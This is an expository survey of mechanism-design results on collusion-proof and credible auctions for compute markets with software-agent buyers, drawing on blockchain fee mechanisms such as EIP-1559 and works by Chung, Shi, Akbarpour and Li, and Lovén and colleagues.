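The later result needs the extra condition on the operator, since the ordinary GPU auction is truthful and off-chain-agreement-proof and fails only because the operator can enter a fake bid.

Resistance to one kind of deal doesn't guarantee resistance to the other. Suppose the GPU market gave its slots away to the two highest bidders. The whole group couldn't do better, but the agent that values a slot at 5 could pay the operator up to 5 for one. Chung and colleagues also construct the opposite case, a "discount auction" with unlimited capacity. Its rules burn all payments and halve the price once more than ten bids are served. If the normal price is 4, a buyer dealing alone with the operator gains nothing from adding a fake bid, which costs 2 and saves the buyer at most 2. But ten buyers who each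 value the service at 4 can add one fake bid between them. They then pay 22 in total for services worth 40 to them, whereas honest bidding would cost them the full 40.

The exception in the last row of the table gives slots away for free. It asks a buyer with value *v* to bid 1/(*v* + 2), which is always less than 1, and the operator draws lots among all bids below 1. If every buyer bids *v* + 1 instead, no bid is below 1, and the operator serves the highest. The mechanism technically passes both tests because bidding 1/(*v* + 2) is best for each buyer individually, while bidding *v* + 1 is best for the group. In practice, self-interested buyers would get a lottery. Chung and colleagues call the mechanism contrived and show that no such exception exists if the same way of bidding has to pass both tests.

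### Allowing deals that hurt nobody

One objection to side-contract-proofness is that it rules out harmless deals. When slots were plentiful, the secret refund to the agent at 2 benefited both parties without harming the other agents. Perhaps a market should allow such refunds and forbid only deals that hurt someone.

Zhang, Park and Wu (2026) studied a requirement of this kind in *Beyond Incentive Compatibility*. They call it rational-harm proofness, and it means that nobody should be able to make an honest participant worse off without also making themselves worse off. This covers even harm that brings no profit. In the GPU auction, the agent at 5 could bid 7.90 out of spite, with no payment from the operator, and cost each winner 2.90. Truthfulness permits this because the agent is no worse off than if it had bid honestly.

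In a market with a single operator and finite capacity, a mechanism also can't combine positive revenue for the operator, truthfulness for buyers, incentive compatibility for the operator, and protection against harm from collusion between the operator and one buyer. It can have any three. A mechanism that gives up only positive revenue serves nobody whenever there are more bids than slots.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a milder version that forbids a deal only if it both profits the pair and harms someone else. The operator's revenue must still be zero, at least if the operator is also required to have no reason to cheat on its own. This largely answers the objection about harmless discounts, since permitting them doesn't let the operator earn money from bids.

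Protection from harm is also no substitute for truthfulness. An auction in which winners pay their own bids provides it automatically, because honest bidders gain nothing that a side deal could take away. Zhang and colleagues still consider it useful where side deals are unavoidable. They note that, for coalitions with two or more buyers, earlier results allow an auction to be both truthful and side-contract-proof only if every buyer and the operator have an expected gain of zero.

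### Do the assumptions fit software buyers?

The first assumption is that side deals are binding. Chung and Shi point to smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that release money when agreed conditions are met. *Transaction Fee Mining and Mechanism Design* (Tang and Zhang, 2023) also assumes that both sides keep their agreements.

Software buyers fit this assumption at least as well as human ones. A marketplace could offer rebates through the same interface that agents use to bid, and an agent with permission to spend money could accept one just before the auction closes. Checking that each side has done its part might be harder than on a blockchain, where a contract can confirm from the published blocks that a bid of 7.90 was included, because a private marketplace may publish nothing. But these particular deals need little proof, since the operator sees the higher bid arrive and an agent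 that pays for a place finds out whether it got one. If one company owns both the operator and the buyer, they don't need a contract.

The model also assumes that a bid costs nothing unless it wins. This isn't quite true on Bitcoin, where a losing transaction stays in the queue and may go through later and pay its fee to a different block producer. Chung and Shi show that charging for this risk makes some otherwise impossible mechanisms possible. Markets in computing time fit the assumption better, because a bid for the three o'clock slot can expire once that slot is sold.

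Checking bidders' identities would make fake bids harder. Tang and Zhang observe that free, anonymous accounts let blockchain participants cheat undetectably, so they can't be penalised. Lovén and colleagues tested software that checked publicly broadcast bids. It let an invented bidder through only after they removed the comparison with a list of registered buyers. Checking identities would undermine the result of Chung and colleagues, which relies on fake bids, but it wouldn't affect Chung and Shi's theorem, because the agent that accepts money to bid 7.90 is a real buyer with a real account.

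The theorems show that cheating can be profitable, but not how profitable. In the simulated service markets of Lovén and colleagues, fake bids raised the operator's revenue by about 0.9% to 2.2% of the total gain from trade. Paying a losing buyer to bid higher changes the price in the same way, so these figures roughly indicate what such a deal might be worth. In the GPU example, such a deal is worth 5.80 out of a total gain of 18, or 32%, but that example has only four bidders and a wide gap between the second and third bids.

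The assumption that one number describes each buyer's value is less realistic, because an agent may need planning and information retrieval together and have no use for either alone. But letting buyers submit more complicated bids doesn't avoid the problem. The market would still have to work when every buyer wanted just one slot, and its rules would then be a fee mechanism of the kind that Chung and Shi rule out. Chung and Shi also leave out buyers who split one bid into several smaller ones. Agents that can easily open more accounts could also cheat this way, which makes the designer's task even harder.

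The assumption that the market runs only once fits agent markets worst. An agent that rents a GPU every hour will meet the same operator again, so the operator has a reputation to protect. But repetition can also help sustain a corrupt arrangement, since either side can punish a broken promise by refusing the next deal, even without a binding contract. An agent may also stop bidding its true value if it expects the operator to use that bid to set a higher minimum price later.

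Tang and Zhang explain that researchers usually study a single auction because incentives in repeated auctions depend on many unpredictable future transactions. Lovén and colleagues also limit their guarantees to one round. There is little research on software buyers. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, covers markets where users state the outcome they want and others compete to deliver it. It found no work on what happens when AI agents replace human traders in both roles.

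## What is regained by burning payments, posting prices or weakening the guarantee?

The impossibility results apply when more buyers are willing to pay the price than the market can serve. One way around them is to keep the price high enough that this rarely happens. Ethereum has tried to do this since August 2021, when it adopted EIP-1559 (Ethereum Improvement Proposal 1559).

### A burned price that follows demand

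Under EIP-1559, Ethereum's software sets a price for each block, called the base fee, and destroys the money users pay at that price. As *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain* explains, the base fee depends only on earlier blocks, so the block producer can't change the current price by adding fake transactions to the block. Users can also add a tip, which the producer keeps. Without tips, the producer would have no reason to include any transactions.

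Suppose the GPU market posts a price of 6, burns whatever it collects and has no tips. The agents at 10 and 8 buy, gaining 4 and 2, the other two stay out, and the market burns 12. All three requirements hold:

- An agent can't gain by lying, because its bid doesn't affect the price and there is a slot for everyone willing to pay it.
- The operator earns nothing whatever it does, and a fake bid that took a slot would cost it 6.
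- A side deal has no profit to share. The agent at 5 would have to pay 6 for a slot, and the operator has no revenue from which to refund the difference.

At a price of 4, the agent at 5 wants a slot too, so there are more buyers than slots and the guarantees no longer all hold. In the "tipless" version that Roughgarden also studied, buyers still bid truthfully, but a losing agent can buy its way in privately, as before. If the market allows tips, the agents at 10 and 8 can outbid the agent at 5 openly, but they have to guess how much it will tip. At a price of 8.50, all the guarantees hold, but one slot stays empty even though the agent at 8 would have paid up to 8 for it.

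Ethereum searches for the right price with a simple formula:

new price = old price × (1 + ⅛ × (amount sold − target) / target)

The reform doubled the maximum block size and made the old maximum the target. A full block therefore raises the base fee by 12.5%, and an empty one lowers it by 12.5%. Blocks need room above the target because the blockchain records only the transactions that were included. If blocks could never exceed the target, a run of full blocks could mean either that the price was too low or that it was exactly right.

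In one of Roughgarden's examples, demand doubles for six blocks. The price that would match demand to the old block size jumps from 33 to 117, but the base fee climbs only to about 62 before demand falls back, while larger blocks fit in the extra transactions.

A market with two GPU slots can't expand in this way, so its target has to be below two, say one. Suppose the same four agents return every hour and the price starts at 6. Both slots sell, so the price rises to 6.75, then 7.59, then 8.54. At that price only the agent willing to pay 10 buys. Sales now match the target, so the price stops rising and the other slot stays idle every hour. A bigger market could set its target closer to its limit, but its price would then react slowly to crowding. With 100 slots and a target of 95, an hour in which every slot sells raises the price by only 0.7%. Zhang and colleagues see the same choice for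 blockchains, which can either keep enough spare capacity to avoid congestion or give up one of the desired properties when congestion occurs.

An operator that runs every round can also manipulate the price. *Base Fee Manipulation In Ethereum's EIP-1559 Transaction Fee Mechanism* (2023) notes that the proofs that EIP-1559 behaves well assume a short-sighted block producer. Suppose the GPU market allows tips, has a target of one slot and charges 6. If the operator serves nobody for two hours, the price falls to 4.59. Three agents then want the two slots, and the agents at 10 and 8 must each tip a little over 0.41 to be sure of one. The operator gave up almost nothing by serving nobody, because the market burns the price.

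### Entry fees and private refunds

Burning the price doesn't stop an operator from demanding money outside the rules. *Characterizing Off-Chain Influence Proof Transaction Fee Mechanisms* gives the example of a block producer that publicly threatens to censor anyone who doesn't pay it $5 privately. With a burned price of 6, the GPU operator could demand an entry fee of 1.90 from each agent. The agents with values of 10 and 8 would still gain 2.10 and 0.10, so they would pay, and the operator would collect 3.80 instead of nothing.

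The three requirements don't rule this out, because the fee isn't revenue under the rules and only moves money from the buyers to the operator.

One remedy is to set the price at the monopoly level and let the operator keep it. No entry fee could then raise the operator's average revenue. But this works only if there is a slot for everyone willing to pay and whoever sets the price knows how buyers' values are distributed. The operator can't supply that information after seeing the bids, because it would choose whatever figure suited it. Randomised rules can handle limited capacity, but the construction in the paper is complex and probably impractical.

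The remedy also makes private refunds possible again, since the operator now has revenue to share with buyers who would otherwise stay out. No mechanism that is truthful for buyers and incentive-compatible for the operator can resist both entry fees and side deals, even if it uses cryptography. Entry fees look like the greater danger in a private marketplace, where the operator writes the terms of service and can call the charge a membership fee.

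Private refunds may also be harder to arrange than the theorems assume. *Incentive-compatible Collusion-resistance via Posted Prices* (Ferreira, Gafni and Resnick, 2024) describes a seller that must charge $10 for an item that a buyer values at $5. The seller secretly refunds $6, so the buyer gains $1 and the seller keeps $4. But a buyer who values the item at $20 can claim to value it at $5 and get the same refund. The seller then earns $4 from someone who would have paid $10. *Revisiting the Primitives of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2024) makes the same point about an operator that charges low-value buyers half of what the item is worth to them, because buyers would then understate their values.

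Ferreira and colleagues therefore count a side deal as a threat only if nobody can exploit it by lying and each party is better off on average. With a single buyer, no such deal exists if the payment isn't burned and the posted price is at or below the monopoly price. Suppose the buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. At a posted price of 8, the operator makes a sale a fifth of the time and earns 1.60 on average. A refund of 3 to anyone who buys would lower the effective price to 5 and raise average revenue to 2.50, so both sides would agree. At a posted price of 4, the operator earns 2.40 on average, and any refund would reduce that.

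Unlike the stricter guarantee, this weaker one lets the operator earn money from bids. But Ferreira and colleagues prove it only for a single buyer, and it depends on the operator not knowing what the buyer would pay. The operator may know that amount if it owns the buying agent, or if it hosts the model behind the agent and can read the agent's instructions.

### Making losing bids costly

Chung and Shi found another way around their impossibility theorem by counting the risk that a losing bid on Bitcoin goes through later and pays a different block producer. In their model, a losing bid *b* that exceeds the bidder's true value *v* costs a cheater γ(*b* − *v*), where γ is between 0 and 1. A fake bid has a true value of zero, so it costs γ*b*. At γ = 0 these bids cost nothing, as in the impossibility theorem. At γ = 1 the cheater assumes the worst, that its losing bid will later have to pay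 in full. A guarantee at γ = 1 is therefore modest, because it deters only players who won't cheat if there is any chance of a loss.

Their "burning second-price auction" charges each winner the highest losing bid and burns part of what the winners pay. With γ = 1 and two slots, the operator receives the sum of the two highest losing bids. In the GPU market, the agents at 10 and 8 pay 5 each, the operator keeps 5 + 2 = 7, and the auction burns the other 3.

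If the operator enters a fake bid of 7.90, each winner pays 7.90 and the two highest losing bids become 7.90 and 5. The operator then takes 12.90, which is 5.90 more than before, but the fake bid may cost it up to 7.90. If it instead persuades the agent bidding 5 to bid 7.90, its take rises by 2.90, but the inflated bid costs the same amount, so the pair can only break even.

This version resists deals with one buyer but not with two. Suppose the operator ignores the bid of 5. The price falls to 2, each winner saves 3, and the operator's take drops from 7 to 2. In a deal with one winner, the operator and that winner would together lose 2. A deal with both winners saves them 6 and costs the operator 5, so the three gain 1 in total.

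To resist deals with up to *c* buyers, the general version adds a lottery:

1. The *k* highest bidders become candidates.
2. The auction draws γ*k*/*c* of them at random, rounded down, and serves only those.
3. Each buyer it serves pays the (*k*+1)st highest bid.
4. The operator receives γ times the sum of the next few losing bids, starting with the one that sets the price. It can count at most as many of these bids as there are buyers served.
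5. The auction burns the rest.

If the operator uses a fake bid to raise the price-setting bid by Δ, it pays an expected penalty of γΔ, so the auction must let it earn at most γΔ by doing this. This is why the auction's revenue includes the factor γ. If the operator lowers the price by Δ to help *c* accomplices, each saves Δ only if it wins, which has probability γ/*c*. Their combined expected saving is γΔ, which is no more than the operator loses.

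This protection reduces the number of buyers served. With 100 candidates, the auction serves all of them when γ = 1 and *c* = 1. It serves 50 when γ falls to 0.5, and 10 if it must also resist deals with five buyers. As γ approaches zero, it serves nobody, consistent with the impossibility theorem. Chung and Shi don't know whether another design could serve more buyers with the same protection.

On a blockchain, candidates take up space in the block even if they lose. Losing bids don't take up GPU time, so a GPU market could fill its slots by admitting more candidates. To resist deals with two buyers at γ = 1, it could make all four agents candidates and draw two winners at random. But the winners' combined value would then average 12.5 instead of 18. With no fifth bid to set the price, the winners would also pay nothing, and the operator would earn nothing.

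### Why larger coalitions require a lottery

Chung and Shi prove that when capacity is limited, a mechanism that ever serves two buyers at once must use randomness to be both truthful and resistant to deals between the operator and two buyers. This holds even at γ = 1.

In such a mechanism, every winner must pay the same price, and anyone who bids above that price must win. If one losing agent raises its bid by Δ, the operator's revenue can change by at most Δ. The price can rise by at most Δ/2, because otherwise two winners could pay the operator to ignore the higher bid. They would save more than Δ between them, and the operator would lose no more than Δ.

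Now suppose two agents are winning with enormous bids and everyone else bids zero. If a third agent raises its bid, the price rises at most half as fast, so the bid eventually exceeds the price and the third agent wins too. Raising that bid to the same enormous level doesn't change the price. Repeating this with a fourth agent, a fifth and so on eventually produces more winners than slots, which is impossible.

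The lottery also needs an honest draw. Chung and Shi assume that the blockchain generates the random numbers, since an operator that ran the draw itself could pick its accomplices as winners.

### Losing bids and burned money in a private market

A private operator can delete its fake bid as soon as the auction closes, so γ is close to zero. An outside record keeper could keep losing bids binding for the next hour, but that alone wouldn't reproduce Bitcoin's deterrent. If the same operator runs the next auction and its fake bid wins, it pays itself and loses only the part that the auction burns and whatever the displaced buyer would have paid. Binding bids would deter the operator more if different operators took turns running the auctions, or if the payments went to someone else.

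Deposits don't easily solve this either. If every bidder had to deposit the full amount of its bid with a third party for an hour, γ would be about 0.000006 at 5% annual interest, and the burning second-price auction would need about 175,000 candidates to serve one buyer. Seizing losing bidders' deposits would make cheating more expensive, but honest losers would forfeit theirs too, so they could no longer safely bid their values. A deposit is useful mainly when someone can prove that a particular bid was fake, which some cryptographic auctions try to make possible.

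Burning has a similar weakness, because the operator can sell access privately. On Ethereum, someone must pay the base fee for every transaction included in a block, but a GPU operator that controls access to the machines could admit an agent without recording a sale. Suppose the burned price is 6 and the operator privately charges 3 to an agent with a value of 10. The agent would gain 7 instead of 4, and the operator would earn 3 instead of nothing. Tang and Zhang describe the same evasion in an auction that burns everything users bid, where a user with a value of 10 bids 0 and privately pays the block producer 5. A private market therefore needs someone other than the operator to match each job to a payment.

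Burning the whole price would also leave the GPU owner unpaid. But the guarantees only require that the operator can't get the money, so the market can send it elsewhere.

### Where else the money can go

The natural recipient is the seller. Lovén and colleagues analyse a market in which buyers' payments go straight to the owners of the computing resources, for example through an escrow service, and the operator earns a fixed fee for each unit delivered. They prove that the operator then can't profit from cheating in a VCG auction, provided that:

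- it has no stake in the resources and no ties to any buyer;
- demand exceeds capacity;
- it earns no fee on units that nobody actually uses.

Suppose the operator of the GPU auction earns 0.50 per slot. It makes 1 from an honest auction and the same if it enters a fake bid of 7.90, because the extra 5.80 goes to the GPU owner. With a 10% commission instead, the fake bid would raise its income from 1 to 1.58. Lovén and colleagues show that any percentage commission, however small, makes some cheating profitable. But the gain from cheating shrinks with the commission, so a low rate could still help if cheating carried some risk. In their simulations, cheating became profitable when they dropped the separate handling of payments, the ban on stakes in the resources or the ban on ties to buyers.

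The proof does not cover side deals. The GPU owner now gains 5.80 from the fake bid and could share that gain with the operator. Any recipient that benefits from higher prices has the same motive and could do the same, unless it has no contact with the operator or an enforced rule bars such payments.

The market could instead return the money to buyers. Ethereum's burn does roughly this, because destroying some of the currency makes the rest more valuable for everyone who holds it. A GPU market would have to design its rebates carefully. Suppose it charges 6 for a slot and shares the proceeds equally among all four agents. An agent that buys a slot gets a quarter of its own payment back, so the real price is 4.50. The agent that values a slot at 5 now wants one too, and agents compete for slots again.

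The market can avoid this by sharing each payment only among the other agents, but then two agents can gain by colluding. If there is a spare slot, the agent who values it at 5 can buy it at a loss of 1 and raise a partner's rebate by 2. Fake accounts are a bigger problem. If the operator registers six of them alongside the four real agents, the fake accounts collect 8 of the 12 that the two winners pay. Rebates therefore need reliable identity checks by someone other than the operator.

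### Paying an operator that earns nothing from an extra sale

A marketplace could pay its operator an amount that doesn't depend on the bids, such as a flat subscription or a fixed fee per period. Ethereum rewards its block producers in much the same way.

A subscription is less neutral when the market runs repeatedly. If each of the four agents pays 1 an hour, the agent that values a slot at 2 never wins one and will eventually leave. To keep collecting that agent's subscription, the operator could occasionally give it a slot that another agent values more. An operator that sets its own subscription can also charge as much as its market power allows. But it has to announce the amount before it sees any bids, so it can't tailor the subscription to the bids as it can with a fake bid.

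A fixed fee from an outside body, such as an association of sellers, avoids the problem of keeping subscribers happy, but the conditions for paying it matter. Zhang and colleagues propose a market run by a committee whose members are mostly honest. The committee draws winners at random from everyone willing to pay a posted price, and shares a fixed fee whenever it serves at least one buyer. This design is truthful, gives the committee no reason to cheat on its own, and prevents corrupt members and their accomplices from profiting at honest participants' expense. It doesn't prevent every side deal. Suppose the price is 6 and the only interested agent values a slot at 5.50. If the corrupt members' share of the fee is 1, they can cover the agent's loss of 0.50 and still gain 0.50 themselves. To remove that motive, the fee would have to be paid even in an hour with no sales.

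However, an operator with a guaranteed fee has no reason to do any work. If handling a job costs it 0.10, it earns more by leaving the machines idle. The fee therefore needs a second part that covers the cost of each job delivered. If that part is 0.50 instead of 0.10, the operator earns 0.40 on every extra sale. With a posted price of 6 and a spare slot, it could then refund 0.35 to an agent that values the slot at 5.70 and still keep 0.05. The closer the per-job payment is to the true cost, the fewer such refunds are profitable.

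## Can buyers trust a sealed auction whose bids only the operator sees?

*Dynamic Posted-Price Mechanisms for the Blockchain Transaction Fee Market* (2021) notes that a block producer controls who wins, but the blockchain can commit to a payment rule. A company that runs a marketplace for GPU time usually controls both the winners and the prices. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) models an operator with this much control, who can do anything that no single buyer would recognise as a breach of the rules.

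The two models therefore restrict the operator in different ways. A block producer can break the rules openly, for instance by leaving out a pending high bid that everyone can see, but it can't change the price formula. Akbarpour and Li's operator can change any price as long as each buyer's outcome looks honest to that buyer.

In the GPU auction, this extra control raises the operator's revenue. If independent software charged both winners the same price, the operator's best option would be to submit the fake bid of 7.90 and collect 15.80. An operator that sets the bills itself can charge 9.90 to the agent that bid 10 and 7.90 to the agent that bid 8, collecting 17.80 out of a possible 18. The agent that bid 10 cannot detect the overcharge. It would have paid 9.90 in an honest auction if two rivals had bid 9.95 and 9.90, and it cannot tell that they didn't.

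Akbarpour and Li's model more closely matches a privately run agent marketplace, although it leaves out some of what such an operator can do. A buyer offered a bribe to change its bid, or asked to pay an entry fee, knows that the operator has broken the rules, so neither counts as the undetected cheating that the model covers. But the buyer might go along with it anyway, so an auction can pass Akbarpour and Li's test and still be open to side deals.

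### Innocent explanations

Akbarpour and Li model the operator as making private telephone calls to bidders, one at a time. On each call it passes on a message and hears a reply, and at the end it announces who won and what they owe. It can call bidders in the wrong order, lie to them about each other, or announce the wrong result.

Each bidder ends up with a record of its own calls, whether it won, and what it paid. A departure from the rules is "safe" if every bidder's record could always have come from an honest operator, given some possible values of the other bidders. An auction is credible if following the rules earns the operator at least as much, on average, as any safe departure.

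The definition also applies outside auctions. Suppose a seller offers a GPU-hour for 4 through an operator that takes a 10% commission. The operator tells the buyer the price is 6, and the buyer accepts. The operator pays the seller 3.60, as it would for an honest sale at 4, and keeps 2.40 instead of 0.40. Neither the seller nor the buyer can tell from what they see that the operator lied about the price.

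Whether the operator can cheat safely depends on what buyers can observe. Akbarpour and Li assume that a bidder knows whether it received the item, so the operator can't secretly sell one item to two bidders by giving one of them a counterfeit. This assumption is reasonable for a painting, but an agent that buys answers from an AI model may find it harder to tell whether it got the model it paid for. An operator in that market could therefore have more ways to cheat safely.

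Buyers can limit the operator's ability to cheat by sharing their bids, but a single holdout can undo this. Suppose a second-price auction sells one GPU slot, and the agents bidding 10, 5 and 2 share their bids while the agent bidding 8 keeps its bid private. The operator can charge the winner 9.90 instead of 8 and let the others assume that the silent agent bid 9.90. Akbarpour and Li show that the second-price auction becomes credible only if all the bidders pool their information.

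### Sealed, truthful and credible

Akbarpour and Li's main result concerns auctions of a single item that earn the operator as much as possible on average. The bidders' values are independent draws from the same regular distribution, and only the winner pays. No such auction can have all three of the following properties:

- It is static, meaning that each bidder submits one bid without learning anything about the others.
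- It is truthful for buyers.
- It is credible.

In a credible static auction, a winner's payment can depend only on its own bid, because otherwise the operator could overcharge it undetected. For example, if an agent that bids 10 sometimes wins at 5 and sometimes at 8, depending on its rivals' bids, the operator can charge 8 when the rules call for 5 and gain 3. Nobody can tell, because 8 is a price the agent could have faced under the rules.

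By Myerson's lemma, a truthful auction has to charge the winner the lowest bid that would still have won. In a competitive auction, that amount depends on the rivals' bids, which only the operator sees. A fixed price would keep bidding truthful without making the winner's payment depend on hidden bids, but it generally earns less than an auction when several buyers compete for one item.

Each of the three standard auction formats gives up a different property. With the revenue-maximising reserve price, they compare as follows:

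| Auction | One sealed bid each | Truthful for buyers | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, so the operator can't charge it more without being caught. The operator also has no reason to pick a lower bidder. But buyers have to work out how far below their values to bid. If four agents compete for one slot, with values spread evenly between 0 and 10 and a reserve of 5, an agent that values the slot at 10 should bid about 7.66.

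In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so buyers can bid what an item is worth to them. But they rely on the operator to report that second-highest bid truthfully. Akbarpour and Li quote a Connecticut auctioneer who ran such auctions by mail. He admitted charging a trusting regular customer the full amount the customer had bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower.

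The ascending, or English, auction is credible even when the operator talks to each bidder privately. The operator doesn't know how high the last bidder will go, so it risks losing the sale if it pretends that a rival is still bidding.

Akbarpour and Li give a general proof that no safe trick can raise the operator's average revenue in an ascending auction that already earns as much as any auction can. Whatever safe trick the operator plays, bidders do best by staying in until the price reaches their value, because they can always leave. If a safe trick raised average revenue, the operator could announce it openly as the rules of the auction. Bidders would behave exactly as before, so the auction would earn more than the maximum, which is a contradiction.

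This argument doesn't work for the second-price auction. If the operator announced that it would charge winners just under their own bids, buyers would stop bidding their true values.

The proof also shows that the ascending auction is credible only because it already maximises revenue. If the reserve were 0 instead of 5, the operator would use fake bids to push the price up to 5. A market designed to sell every GPU-hour, however low the bids, therefore can't rely on this result. The result also doesn't apply when the operator knows that some buyers tend to have higher values than others, because the operator would want to hold those buyers to a higher reserve. Akbarpour and Li show that the auction can be credible in this case if its rules openly set different prices for different buyers.

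Credibility requires more than protection from fake bids. Komo and colleagues show that an operator can stop an ascending auction partway, finish with a sealed second-price round, and still not profit on average from entering fake bids. That hybrid isn't credible, because the operator can read the final bids and charge the winner more than the second-highest bid.

Running several rounds takes time. Akbarpour and Li note that some online advertising auctions must finish within milliseconds, and the phone-based agent described by Lovén and colleagues needs its whole answer within about 200 milliseconds. But for a GPU slot that lasts an hour, software bidders could answer a hundred price calls in the time a person takes to answer one. Giving up the single sealed bid should therefore be less of a drawback in such a market than in one with human bidders. Akbarpour and Li also extend the positive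 result from a single item to a class of markets that includes two slots for buyers who each want one.

A first-price auction can lose its credibility if the operator's costs are private. In *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) prove that no static auction can then credibly earn the maximum revenue, though they find that an ascending auction still can. Suppose serving a job costs the operator 2 and buyers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 10. The operator would earn the most on average by refusing every buyer whose value is below 6. But if the best sealed bid is 5, accepting it earns a profit of 3, and the buyer can't tell that the rules called for a refusal. Buyers who expect this have less reason to bid high. A compute marketplace may well have this problem, since buyers rarely know what electricity costs the operator or what else it could do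 with the machine.

### When services share capacity

In 2026, Lovén and colleagues extended the three-way conflict to markets where many services share servers and network links. They describe the capacity with a polymatroid, which sets a limit *f*(*S*) on the total that each group of buyers *S* can receive. Adding a buyer to a group never lowers the limit, and it raises a large group's limit by no more than it would raise the limit of a smaller group inside it.

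The two GPU slots are a simple case. A single agent has a limit of one slot, and any larger group has a combined limit of two because there are only two slots.

The opportunity to cheat comes from agents competing for the same capacity. For agents *i* and *j*, with the agents in *S* already served, Lovén and colleagues measure this by the gap

γ(*i*, *j* | *S*) = *f*(*S* with *i*) + *f*(*S* with *j*) − *f*(*S*) − *f*(*S* with both).

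Before anyone has a slot, the gap between the agents at 8 and 5 is 1 + 1 − 0 − 2 = 0, because there is room for both. Once the agent at 10 has a slot, the gap is 2 + 2 − 1 − 2 = 1, because only one slot is left. A polymatroid is "non-modular" if at least one of these gaps is positive. If each agent had its own reserved machine, every gap would be zero and no agent's bid would affect another's price.

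In a VCG auction without a reserve price, these gaps account for everything the buyers pay. Agent *i* pays

*p*ᵢ = the sum of γ(*i*, *j* | *B*ⱼ) × *b*ⱼ over all agents *j* that bid less than *i*,

where *b*ⱼ is *j*'s bid and *B*ⱼ is the set of other agents, apart from *i*, that bid more than *j*. For the agent at 10, the gap is 0 with the agent at 8, 1 with the agent at 5 and 0 with the agent at 2, so it pays 5. Every unit of revenue is a gap multiplied by a rival's bid, and the paying agent can't see that bid.

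According to the theorem, no static sealed-bid mechanism on a non-modular polymatroid can be all three of revenue-maximising, truthful for buyers and credible. The theorem assumes a single operator acting alone, and buyers who each have one private value per unit of service. It also assumes that these values are drawn independently from regular distributions that don't put a positive probability on any single value.

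There must also be a positive probability that two agents compete for the same capacity, the lower bid affects what the higher bidder pays, and the lower bid could rise without changing who gets what. If all the agents' values come from the same distribution, any positive gap is enough to guarantee this.

Lovén and colleagues show that this condition can't simply be dropped. In their example, two agents share a server that can supply up to 2 units to each agent and 3 in total. Everyone knows that the first agent values a unit at between 10 and 11, and the second at between 1 and 2. The revenue-maximising operator always sells the first agent 2 units for 20 and the second agent 1 unit for 1. Neither agent would accept a different bill as honest, so the operator can't cheat. It already knows enough to set fixed prices, so it doesn't need the bids.

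The proof first derives the form that a truthful, revenue-maximising mechanism must take. The mechanism serves agents in order of their "virtual values", the revenue the operator can expect from serving each one, and charges them according to Myerson's formula. The operator then raises a lower-ranked agent's report by an amount δ, small enough that the new report stays below the next bid up and within the range of values the agent could plausibly have.

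No allocation changes, but if the values come from the same distribution, the agent just above pays γ × δ more. In the GPU auction, raising the report of 5 to 7.90 adds 1 × 2.90 to the bill of the agent at 8. That agent sees nothing wrong, as with a fake bid. Finding a profitable change like this takes the operator little more work than sorting the bids.

Lovén and colleagues use a stricter definition of credibility than Akbarpour and Li do. The operator must be unable to gain from dishonesty whatever the bids are, rather than just on average. The stricter definition makes little difference to the impossibility result here, although it would normally weaken one. The operator can raise a report whenever that pays and behave honestly otherwise, so it also gains on average.

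A market that gives up maximum revenue can still have the other two properties with a single sealed bid if it posts a price and serves the agents willing to pay it in a fixed order of priority. Every unit sells at that price, so the operator can't charge more by lying about rival bids. However, if the price of the GPU slots is 4, the priority order might put an agent willing to pay 5 ahead of one willing to pay 10.

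### How much the operator can gain

Lovén and colleagues also define a "Cost of Non-Credibility", which compares a dishonest operator with an honest one. One version is the value lost because the wrong buyers get served or capacity stands idle, divided by the total value an honest market would create. A second version divides the operator's extra revenue by the same total. The sum of the two is the buyers' loss as a share of that total.

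The two versions can differ widely. In the GPU auction, the fake bid of 7.90 gains the operator 32% of the total value, and no value is lost. If the third agent instead values a slot at 3 and the operator hides one of the slots, the operator's revenue rises from 6 to 8, but the value created falls from 18 to 10. As shares of the original 18, the operator gains 11% and the buyers lose 56%, for a net loss of 44%.

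To see how large the gains might be in a bigger market, Lovén and colleagues simulated two small service networks. On one, 135 agents competed for capacity, and on the other, 68. They tested each combination of network, auction and spread of values over 300 rounds. The operator either raised a real agent's report by half of the available room or added the best of three candidate fake bids. Its extra revenue, as a share of the total value in an honest market, was:

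| Auction | Raising a real report | Adding a fake bid |
|---|---|---|
| VCG, full capacity | 0.003–0.011% | 1.44–2.25% |
| Revenue-maximising, half capacity | 0.004–0.018% | 0.91–1.70% |
| Winners pay their own bids | 0 | 0 |

No buyer could have detected either kind of cheating in the first two auctions, and neither kind reduced the total value created. The best fake bid was always just below a winning bid, so it raised prices without displacing a winner. With only 90 or 45 agents, capacity never filled up, and the operator could rarely gain by raising a report.

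These results partly support the view that the problem is small. The operator can raise a price only as far as the next bid up, and bids lie close together in a crowded market. If 135 values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, neighbouring values are less than 0.01 apart on average, and few firms would risk their reputation for so small a gain.

But the smallest figures come from a very limited form of cheating, in which raising one report changed only the bill of the agent ranked just above. In a public ascending version of the same market, a forged bid changed every payment that depended on it, and would have brought in 0.2% to 0.6% if the buyers' checks hadn't caught it. Buyers in a sealed auction couldn't have run those checks, because they don't see the bids.

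The simulations also left out the most profitable form of cheating, billing each winner separately for just under its own bid. Suppose many agents have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the market can serve half of them. An honest operator would charge about 0.50, and the winners' average value is 0.75, so the buyers would keep a third of the total value. An operator that bills them separately could take nearly all of that third, however crowded the market is. This counts as undetectable under Lovén and colleagues' definition, since enough rivals could always have bid that high.

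Such bills would often be hard to believe. An agent that bids 0.95 and pays 0.949 would have to believe that half the crowd bid at least that much. If it knows roughly what other buyers pay, it will suspect the bill. Publishing one price for all the winners would stop separate billing, as long as every buyer sees the same announcement. The operator could then gain only by raising the common price, which is worth a percent or two in a market like the simulated one. Akbarpour and Li point out that the operator can still cheat when the price is published, because each losing bidder can believe that someone else's bid set it.

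The finding that no value was lost also depends on buyers still bidding truthfully. Once they suspect that the operator is charging them nearly what they bid, they have a reason to bid less, and some slots may then go to agents that value them less. The simulations don't measure this effect or include hidden capacity or favoured affiliates, which can waste value directly.

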